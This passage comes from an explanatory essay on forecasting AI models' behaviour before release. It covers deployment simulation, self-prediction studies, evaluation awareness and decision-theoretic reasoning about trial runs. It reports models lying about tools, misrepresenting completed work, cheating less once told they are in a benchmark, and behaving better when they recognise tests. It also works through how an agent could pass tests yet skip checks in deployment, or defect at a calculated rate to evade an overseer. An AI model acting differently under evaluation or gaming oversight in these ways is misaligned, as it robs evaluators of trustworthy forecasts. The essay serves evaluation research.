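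The real rates weren't stable either. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of that. The rate being forecast therefore changes over time, and the researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

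### Old and mismatched inputs

The forecasts were less accurate when the inputs were badly out of date. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations to 2.44 with the public ones. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time.

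Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65 across five OpenAI models. With WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in its deployment. But in six categories closely connected with agents' work, such as misrepresenting completed work or lying about tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they left little room for anything like a long task.

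Agents that work with files and online services are even harder to simulate, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge (GPT-5.4) a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the tools the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this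 setting, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error.

Most companies will have simpler test environments. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation before customers meet them. Any tool that would change something returns a made-up response in the correct format. These tests run quickly and have caught failed tool calls, but they don't capture delays, lasting changes or side effects in the real systems. If the slow check takes no time in the simulation and ten minutes in reality, an agent might run it in every trial and skip it at work, even without noticing that it was being tested.

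OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Can the model recognise the simulation?

A forecast from trial runs is also less accurate if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues measured this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had separate runs of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classify them as real use or evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model.

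| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as evaluations | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The simulated conversations were close to the real ones on all three measures, differing by at most a factor of 2.6. The classifier labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, a slightly smaller share than for real traffic. It seems to have recognised conventional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Several of the real conversations it wrongly labelled as evaluations came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

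These are good results for anyone who wants a trial run that the model can't tell from deployment, but they come from an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, the previous model wrote the replies in the prefix, and a candidate that could recognise its own writing might notice that it hadn't written them. It is unclear whether models can recognise their own writing. Blandfort and Pawar cite two studies that found above-chance recognition and another, covering ten models, that found almost none.

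### Asking a model what it would do

Asking a model how it will behave takes much less effort than simulating a deployment, and it can cover situations that nobody can stage. Research on whether a model has a special advantage in forecasting itself largely starts with Binder and colleagues, who in 2024 compared models trained to predict themselves with outside models trained on the same facts. The 30,000 training questions were about short answers, such as what the second character would be, and the tests used kinds of prompt left out of training. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

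| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, which rules out one of them being more capable as the explanation. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The models trained to predict themselves were also better calibrated. When a model's answers varied between runs, its predictions roughly matched how often each answer came up, although its training data didn't include those frequencies.

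Even with the right weights and tens of thousands of practice questions, a model still got half of the answers wrong on questions about a word or a number. On longer outputs, the models did no better than always guessing the most common result. They couldn't predict the sentiment or length of a film review they would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon their own answers when challenged. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Training in self-prediction also didn't clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with another instance of itself, which a twin in the prisoner's dilemma would need to do.

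Later studies have mostly made the advantage look smaller. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, adding a misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, yet both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would use certain built-in functions at 92%, but it used one in only one of five samples. It had considered the approach it took in the other four but judged it unusual.

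Zeng and colleagues also repeated the comparison between models. A version of Qwen sometimes predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction, but general ability seemed to matter at least as much as having the same weights. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for predicting whether a model's answer will be correct. Across five models predicting and five being predicted, the models were not consistently better at judging themselves. A 2025 study by Song and colleagues found that models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises that study in an overview that calls the evidence mixed.

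The clearest recent evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which models explained their answers and other models used the explanations to predict what the first ones would say if details of the question changed. In all five model families tested, a model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both thought an employee was likely to quit, but for different reasons, and their answers diverged when the employee was given more education and a longer time in the job. All five predicting models got the new answer right with the self-explanation and wrong with the other one. However, the predicting models started from an answer the model had already given to a very similar question, which makes the test closer to a trial run than to a question about future behaviour alone.

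*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can draw on the concepts they have learned, not necessarily because they observe their own decision-making. This explanation fits much of the evidence. If it is right, a copy's advantage should be largest where the answer follows quickly from those concepts, and should shrink where the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning or a tool's response.

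### Forecasts about AI agents in general

The questions closest to a release decision concern how often a model will do something harmful or careless. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 models on nine evaluations of this sort, including giving in to pushback, exploiting flaws in a task's scoring and breaking rules as an agent. Each evaluation had many conditions, and the researchers checked whether a forecast could tell in which conditions the model misbehaved more. The average correlations were low for almost every method that consulted the model:

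| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown that same record | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about *themselves*, shown the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

(These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.91, which compares categories whose rates differ enormously.)

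When models could see the test items, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The only reliable effect of using the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Without the test items, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of a capable AI agent in general. Larger and newer models were no better at predicting their own behaviour, though the study was too small to rule out a slight improvement.

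Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned how AI assistants tend to behave from text about them, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. They also point out that a tendency such as "gives in to pushback 30% of the time" may not be represented anywhere during a single run, since it exists only in what the weights would do over many runs. By contrast, the second character of a one-word answer might be available as soon as the model has worked out the word.

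How much this matters depends on how much models differ. On a capability test, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, the average of other models' behaviour had a correlation of 0.83 with a given model's results. On one test of whether agents follow a policy, the correlation was −0.09. A company that asked its model about the slow check would probably get a fairly accurate forecast if all such models treat checks alike, and a poor one otherwise.

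### Training a copy as a forecaster

If models can't report their tendencies, a copy might learn to predict them. The training changes behaviour, as it did in Binder and colleagues' models, but this need not be a serious problem. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three open models to predict their own behaviour, with records of how each had behaved before training. Updating the records as the weights changed made no significant difference to the results.

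All three models improved, and some of the gain carried over to kinds of question they hadn't practised. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training models to predict the effect of prompt edits also improved their predictions about hints planted in a question, which the training had left out. Blandfort and Pawar found less transfer. Their models learned to state the rates they had practised, but this didn't help them predict their behaviour from the exact test items.

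A company can also keep the agent unchanged and train a separate copy to do the forecasting. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) did this for two small reasoning models in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. Their forecaster starts with the target model's weights. It reads one complete run, including the written reasoning, and predicts how likely the target is to give the same answer on another run. They ran the target ten times on each question to produce the training data. A second version predicts which parts of the question the answer depends on.

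For Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster was a trained copy of the model, and its predictions about repeated runs had a rank correlation of 0.74 with what happened. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both far larger, read the same runs and scored 0.22 and 0.27. Sharing the target's weights was not enough to give the copy this advantage. OLMo-3-7B-Think, the other target, did considerably worse than both large models when it read its own reasoning without special training.

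Starting from OLMo's weights helped the trained forecaster. With random starting weights, its correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.48 for repeated runs and from 0.72 to 0.53 for the parts of the question. Levy and colleagues didn't try starting from a different trained model, so the benefit may come from general knowledge of language and reasoning rather than from being a copy. After training on two sets of questions, the forecaster had a correlation of almost zero for repeated runs on a third set, made up of logic puzzles. This rose to 0.44 after a short period of training on the puzzles.

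Forecasting is harder when the developer hasn't finished training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether fine-tuning on a given set of data would make them noticeably more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. The score is the probability that a forecaster ranks a case where this happened above one where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. Among leading models asked to forecast those models' behaviour instead of their own, the best scored 0.653. A purpose-built system that combined a language model's ratings of the training data with simple statistics, such as how often each kind of misalignment had appeared in earlier experiments, scored 0.801.

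The models being predicted were weaker than the outside forecasters, so their low score may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than poor self-knowledge. Even so, having the weights that the training will start from evidently helps a model little in this task, and most of the useful information was in the data.

### Does the forecast change when the model changes?

As with the similarity scores in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that a forecast is tied to the agent's choice. A more direct test is to change the model and see whether the forecast changes too.

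In a small experiment, Binder and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it further on another model's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its forecasts then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The forecasts partly followed the change in the weights, but most were wrong.

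Deployment simulation allows the same test on a larger scale, because a developer can have two models reply to the same prefixes. Any difference between their rates, beyond sampling noise, must then come from the models. The best example is the forecast for lying about tools, in which GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's old conversations contained about three times as many such lies as GPT-5.2 had told in real use. After release, GPT-5.4 did lie about tools about three times as often. Neither the old conversations nor the previous rate could have revealed this increase. Such a forecast depends strongly on the model's weights, even if it doesn't identify which conversations will contain a lie.

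Calculator hacking shows that a copy with the same weights can behave differently from the released model, because the behaviour also depended on something in the live system that the simulation lacked. A developer can look for such gaps before the next release by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing how often each behaviour appears with its known rate in use. If the simulation underestimates a behaviour in the current model, its forecast of that behaviour for the next model deserves little trust, even if the copy is exact.

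## What should evaluators assume about an agent that knows it is being forecast?

An evaluator who has tested a model needs to know how well its behaviour in the tests predicts its behaviour after release. A model that knows about the forecast faces a different question, which is whether its own choice is evidence about what the evaluator predicted. The model's answer doesn't settle the evaluator's question, because a model that regards its choice as independent of the forecast may still be perfectly predictable, and believing the two are correlated doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way once deployed.

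Kovařík and colleagues show how much an evaluator's conclusion can depend on assuming that an agent behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Suppose the odds that a coding assistant is misaligned are even, and that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code on 1% of tasks, including tests. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise every test and write secure code for it, it passes as reliably as an aligned one, and the odds remain even.

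### Causal and evidential agents in a trial

Suppose the model in the slow check runs at temperature zero, and its goal is for the deployed run to do well. The company forecasts from a single trial run, and saving time during the trial has no value to the model. The model's choice depends on whether it can tell the trial from the deployed run, and on its other beliefs.

| Reasoning | Recognises which run it is in? | Further belief | In the trial | Deployed | Forecast |
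|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | It is certainly the deployed run | Skips | Skips | Right |
| Causal | No | It is equally likely to be either run | Checks | Checks | Right |
| Evidential | No | Both runs will act alike | Checks | Checks | Right |
| Causal | Yes | None needed | Checks | Skips | Wrong |
| Evidential | Yes | Its trial run checked, whatever it does now | Checks | Skips | Wrong |
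| Evidential | Yes | Its choices in the two runs tend to match | Checks | Checks | Right |

When the predictor and the agent receive the same input, the forecast is right however the agent reasons, because the same weights perform the same computation. The evaluator can rely on the correlation between forecast and action even if the agent ignores it in making its decision.

When the inputs in trial and deployment differ, an evidential agent can mislead the evaluator as badly as a causal one. It knows that checking in a trial earns the wide permissions, so it may be sure that its trial run checked. Its choice in deployment then gives it no further evidence about the forecast, and it gets 11 by skipping the check instead of 10 by checking. So a company that learns from a questionnaire that its model rejects CDT has learned little about whether the model's trial runs are reliable.

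A model can behave differently when tested without reasoning about forecasts. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. The same software controlled the car in the laboratory and on the road, but the laboratory results came from a part of it that ordinary driving never used.

Evaluation awareness can split a language model's policy in the same way:

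test input → A(test) ← weights → A(deployed) ← real input

The weights are still a common cause of both acts. But if the test input reveals that it is a test, the weights may cause behaviour that never occurs on real input. The evaluator then learns about the wrong part of the policy. In the extreme case, every model the evaluator thinks possible behaves equally well in recognised tests, and the results can't separate the good models from the bad ones.

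### A model that skips 2% of checks in tests and 10% at work

Suppose a model recognises every test and skips the slow check in 2% of tests but 10% of deployed tasks. The next table gives typical results for an evaluator who doesn't know this, with a standard 95% confidence interval for the skip rate.

| Test runs | Skips | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% |
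| 10,000 | 200 | 1.7% to 2.3% |

With 50 runs, the interval is wide enough to include the true deployed rate. With 1,000 runs it is too narrow, and with 10,000 the evaluator is very confident of a rate that is a fifth of the true one. Over 10,000 real tasks, the company would expect about 200 skipped checks and get about 1,000.

The total error has two parts, which combine as follows when the evaluator makes *n* runs:

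typical error = √(0.08² + 0.02 × 0.98 / n)

The 0.08 is the gap between the rates, and the other term is the sampling error. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical error only from 8.12 to 8.00 percentage points.

Real models recognise some tests and miss others, and they sometimes mistake real work for a test. Let *h* be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and *f* the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. If it skips 2% of checks when it thinks it is in a test and 10% otherwise, the gap between the deployed rate and the measured one is:

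(h − f) × 8 percentage points

An evaluator can close the gap by making tests harder to recognise, which lowers *h*. The gap also closes if deployment looks more like testing, which raises *f*, or if the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this last property evaluation invariance. An invariant model could recognise every test and the results would be just as useful.

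If the company has released an earlier model, it could measure that model's gap and use it to correct the new forecast. Suppose the earlier model had the rates in the example and the new one skips 1% of checks in tests. Adding the old gap of 8 points gives a forecast of 9%, while multiplying by the old ratio of 5 gives 5%. The test results don't show which correction is right. Either would be too small if the new model were better at recognising tests.

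An evaluator may also miss a skip that happens during a test. Kovařík and colleagues add an action they call "pretend", which serves a misaligned system's goals but looks like compliance. For example, an agent could start the slow check and ignore its result. If the company's records show only that the check ran, the evaluator will count this as a success in every trial, including those the agent believes are real work.

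### How well do models recognise tests?

Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

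To apply these scores to the example, suppose each model's ratings form two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. A model with a score of 0.89 could then recognise about 81% of tests while mistaking about 19% of real tasks for tests. It would skip about 3.5% of checks in tests and 8.5% in real use. A model with a score of 0.76 would skip about 4.5% in tests and 7.5% in real use.

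But those calculations assume that the model asks itself the question and acts on the answer. Li and colleagues measured only the ability and deliberately left out the tendency to use it, which they regard as harder to measure.

Their results also bear on the practice of replaying old conversations with a new model. Models rated transcripts from their own family as only slightly more realistic than those from other families. The writer's style mattered more. Every model rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models, and the difference persisted when the rating model rewrote up to the last nine messages.

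Checking a model's output for remarks about being tested is a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it thought it was being tested, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses contained such a sign.

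Removing the remarks may not change the behaviour either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to code more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The gap between tests and deployment was still 7 percentage points, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

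*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that models' remarks about being tested correlate with inflated safety scores. Such remarks roughly doubled after about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or deleting the remarks hardly changed models' answers. Both findings could be true if recognising a test affects a model's answer whether or not the model mentions it.

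### How much does recognition change behaviour?

For many models, the effect on behavior seems to be small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

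Newer models may respond more strongly to being told they are in a benchmark. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

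Fable 5.2's ratio is close to the factor of five in the slow-check example. A correction based on the previous model could be far too small. Scaling Fable 5.2's 7% by Fable 5.1's ratio gives about 7.5%, compared with the measured 34%. This evidence is tentative because it comes from one artificial task, and even the 34% comes from a test, though an unlabeled one.

Anthropic's own figures for the related Claude Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret. According to cheema, the company used interpretability tools to look inside the model during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the company says almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect. An evaluator can't correct a forecast with the 43% alone, because a transcript counts the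 same whether the model's behaviour improved a lot, improved a little or got worse.

An agent that knows it is being forecast may do worse as a result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation greatly improved its performance if the stated purpose was correct and greatly reduced it if the purpose was wrong.

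A model's guess about *what* a test measures can matter more than knowing that it is being tested. If a model mistook the slow-check trial for a test of speed, it might skip the check there but do it at work. The company would then withhold the wide permissions from a model that had earned them.

A fivefold gap like the one in the example is therefore possible for some current models on some tasks, but evaluators have no grounds for assuming that the gap is that large, or that models always behave better in tests than in deployment. They have to measure the gap for the behaviour they care about. More realistic inputs help, but differences between the test system and the live one can still make a forecast inaccurate, as happened with calculator hacking in the study by Williams and colleagues.

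Evaluators can also change the model's internal state during the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes adding a vector to a model's internal activity that suppressed its awareness of being tested. The model then behaved in tests as it did when deployed. The researchers had planted the difference in behaviour themselves, so they knew what success would look like, but an evaluator of a new model wouldn't know this.

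### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also be wrong because somebody acted on it. Suppose a company adds a reminder to the instructions of any agent forecast to skip more than 5% of its checks. It forecasts 10% for one agent and adds the reminder, and the agent then skips 1%. The forecast may have been right about what would have happened without the reminder, but it looks ten times too high in the deployment records.

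The most accurate forecast is sometimes harmful. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast over 70% triggers the extra care, which makes the forecast far too high. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without the extra care and with a 90% risk of death.

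The company could instead ask for two forecasts of the skip rate, one with the reminder and one without it. Its decision can't make either forecast false, but it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. A forecaster that wants a high score then has a reason to steer the company towards the more predictable option.

Hudson's numbers show how, using an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Say the company can deploy the agent with either of two sets of tools and wants as many checks as possible. The forecaster knows that the agent will check 50% of the time with the first set and 25% of the time with the second. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens:

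- honest forecasts: the company chooses the first set, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69
- a false forecast of 20% for the first set: the company chooses the second, and the expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The lie pays because an event with a probability of 25% is easier to predict than one with a probability of 50%.

Hudson's remedy is to have two forecasters compete, each scored on its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering the company towards a predictable option then raises both forecasters' accuracy equally, so neither's score improves. Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium and that in every equilibrium the company picks the option it would prefer if it knew the truth.

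Using two copies of one model as the competitors would weaken the incentive to be honest. Hudson's argument assumes that each forecaster treats its rival's forecast as fixed. If two exact copies receive the same question at temperature zero, they give the same answer and both score zero, whether the answer is honest or not. A forecaster that reasons evidentially would know this and have no reason to prefer the truth, while one that reasons causally would falsely assume that its rival's answer is independent of its own and try to be more accurate, which in this case helps the evaluator.

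Release decisions also limit what evaluators can learn about the accuracy of their forecasts. If a company forecasts that a model will skip 30% of its checks and cancels the release, nobody finds out whether the model would have done so. The company can check only the forecasts that were favorable enough for it to release the model.

### Telling the agent its forecast

A forecast can alter behaviour more directly if the agent learns of it. Both CDT and EDT recommend skipping the slow check once an agent knows its permissions. If the company announces the forecast "check" and grants the wide permissions, an agent that follows either theory will skip the check and make the forecast false, so "skip" is the only forecast the company can announce accurately.

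For forecasts of a rate, let *g(x)* be the share of tasks on which the agent checks after the company tells it that the forecast is *x*. The announcement is accurate only if:

g(x) = x

Suppose an agent becomes more careless the more reliable it believes itself to be. When told that it checks with probability x, it checks with probability g(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x. It therefore checks 90% of the time when told that it never does and 40% of the time when told that it always does, and the only accurate forecast is 60%. At least one accurate forecast always exists if *g* is continuous, but there may be none if *g* jumps. For example, no forecast is accurate for an agent that always checks when told a figure below 50% and never checks otherwise.

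The company can estimate *g* by including different forecasts in the instructions for its trial runs. A trial with no forecast would be a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it sees one in its actual work.

A model can also learn from descriptions of itself during training. The researchers who planted the behaviour described above first trained the model on documents stating that it used type hints in evaluations but not in deployment. They then trained it further, so the documents alone may not have been enough. Still, a developer that publishes forecasts of its models' behaviour should expect later models to read them.

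### Agents that ignore their influence on others

Kovařík and colleagues suggest that developers might choose an AI system's decision theory to make the system easier to evaluate. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes one such theory, LCDT, or "lonely CDT". An LCDT agent reasons like a CDT agent, except that it first cuts the last arrow in every path in its causal graph from its own act to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions. It replaces those arrows with fixed expectations about the decisions.

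In a slow-check trial, the relevant path is:

A(trial) → company's decision → permissions → U

The LCDT agent treats its choice as having no effect on the company's decision, so it expects the same permissions whether it checks or skips. If it values saving time in the trial at all, it skips, even if it knows it is in a trial. It also skips when deployed, so the forecast is right, unlike the forecast for a CDT agent that recognised the trial.

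LCDT thus extends the independence assumption to decisions that the agent can influence. This deliberately gives the agent a false model of the world so that tests of the agent are informative. One defender of LCDT describes the aim as an agent that misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training.

The proposal tests this on an agent that can't tell whether an overseer is watching. In the simplest version, the agent passes through one training stage and then one deployment stage. Defecting in training brings 1 and ends the game, defecting in deployment brings 4, and cooperating throughout brings nothing. If the agent defects with probability *p* at each stage, it can expect:

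p + (1 − p) × 4p = 5p − 4p²

The agent's expected payoff is highest at *p* = 5/8, where it is about 1.56. An agent that follows this policy gets through training 3 times in 8. An LCDT agent believes that nothing it does can affect the overseer, so only the deployment stage gives it a reason to prefer one act over the other. It always defects, which reveals its tendency in training and gets it a payoff of 1.

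An agent like this would be of limited use. It couldn't ask a person to open a door, because it would expect the person to do the same thing whether it asked or not. Its defenders mostly want it to imitate some trustworthy person or system, a job that doesn't require influencing anyone.

Commenters on the proposal found deeper problems. One imagined an LCDT agent that burns a person's kite. The agent cannot believe that this affects what the person decides to do next, so it must expect either that the kite survived or that the person may go on flying a kite that no longer exists. A defender accepted that the agent's beliefs would be incoherent when it chose, but thought it could still imitate well and learn from experience.

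An LCDT agent might also swap the wiring of two buttons before somebody presses one. It would believe it had changed the effect of the person's decision but not the decision itself. Because it ignores any harm that reaches people through their decisions, it might accept a great deal of such harm for a tiny gain elsewhere. The defender's answer was that the agent would do so openly in training, where developers could correct it. That works only if training includes a situation in which the harm shows.

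The main difficulty for evaluators is that the agent has to know which parts of the world are agents. If it represents a person as a collection of physical parts, none of which counts as an agent, it cuts nothing. In a commenter's related example, somebody runs 1,000 copies of the agent and has a simple program reward them for a particular act. The agent may think it is one of the copies and act for the reward, since the program isn't an agent either.

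Many companies would use such a program to turn trial results into permissions. If an LCDT agent saw a script in the path rather than a person, it would leave the arrow in place. It would then check in the trial and skip the check at work, like the CDT agent it was meant to improve on.

### A test with a copy, an unrelated model and a coin

Developers could test more directly how a model responds to being forecast by varying who made the forecast and how much depends on it. The following test uses the slow check and keeps the value of saved time at 1, but varies the value of the wide permissions, W, from prompt to prompt.

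In one version of the prompt, the forecast comes from a trial run of the model's own weights. In another, it comes from an unrelated model that has studied the agent's past behaviour. In both, the forecaster correctly predicted 75% of the earlier agents that checked and 75% of those that skipped. If the model applies this record to itself, the correlation ρ between its choice and the prediction is 0.5. In a third version, the company set the permissions by tossing a coin, which happened to match 75% of past choices. Here ρ is zero, because the next toss is independent of the model's choice.

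When ρ is 0.5, checking is worth 0.75W under EDT and skipping is worth 0.25W + 1, so checking is better when W is above 2. The test should use values of W on both sides of 2, such as 1.5, 3 and 10. CDT recommends skipping at all of them, unless the model thinks it might be the trial run.

| What the model does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Skips at every value, with all three forecasters | It treats its choice as independent of the forecast |
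| Checks above W = 2 for the copy and the unrelated model, but never for the coin | It treats its choice as evidence, as EDT does |
| Checks above W = 2 for the copy only | It gives special weight to shared weights, or thinks it may be the trial run |
| Checks for the coin as well, when W is high | It responds to the matching record or the size of the reward, without asking what links them |
| Checks at every value, including 1.5 | It values the check for its own sake |

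The coin serves as a control because random similarity scores swayed some models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment. Without it, evaluators could mistake the same susceptibility for evidential reasoning.

If the model checks only for the copy, evaluators can separate the two explanations with a further prompt. They can add that the deployed agent's instructions contain a code word missing from the trial run's, and that the forecaster's record was just as good despite this difference. A causal reasoner that had thought it might be the trial run now knows that it isn't, and should skip. A model that sees both runs as the work of one decision procedure has no reason to change.

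The test needs a few other controls. In one, the company sets the permissions after seeing whether the model checks, so checking is better under either theory whenever W is above 1. A model that skips the check even then has probably misunderstood the payoffs. Another set of prompts should replace the check with a neutral choice between two buttons, because developers train models to be careful, and a model may run a safety check for that reason alone.

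The model may also have its own estimate of ρ, which will be low if it is confident that it knows its policy well. In separate runs, the researchers should ask the model how likely a forecast of "check" is if it checks, and how likely if it skips. The first probability minus the second is the model's own ρ, and an evidential reasoner should start checking when W exceeds 1/ρ.

The main test takes 900 runs, 100 for each combination of three forecasters and three values of W. The standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a sharp switch at the threshold but not a slight drift.

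A model may also recognise the puzzle and repeat a familiar answer. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest comparing prompts that state no purpose with prompts that state the true purpose or a false one, to see how much the answers change. The developer could then repeat the test inside ordinary work, with real trial runs and permissions that take effect, to see whether the model switches at the same value of W.
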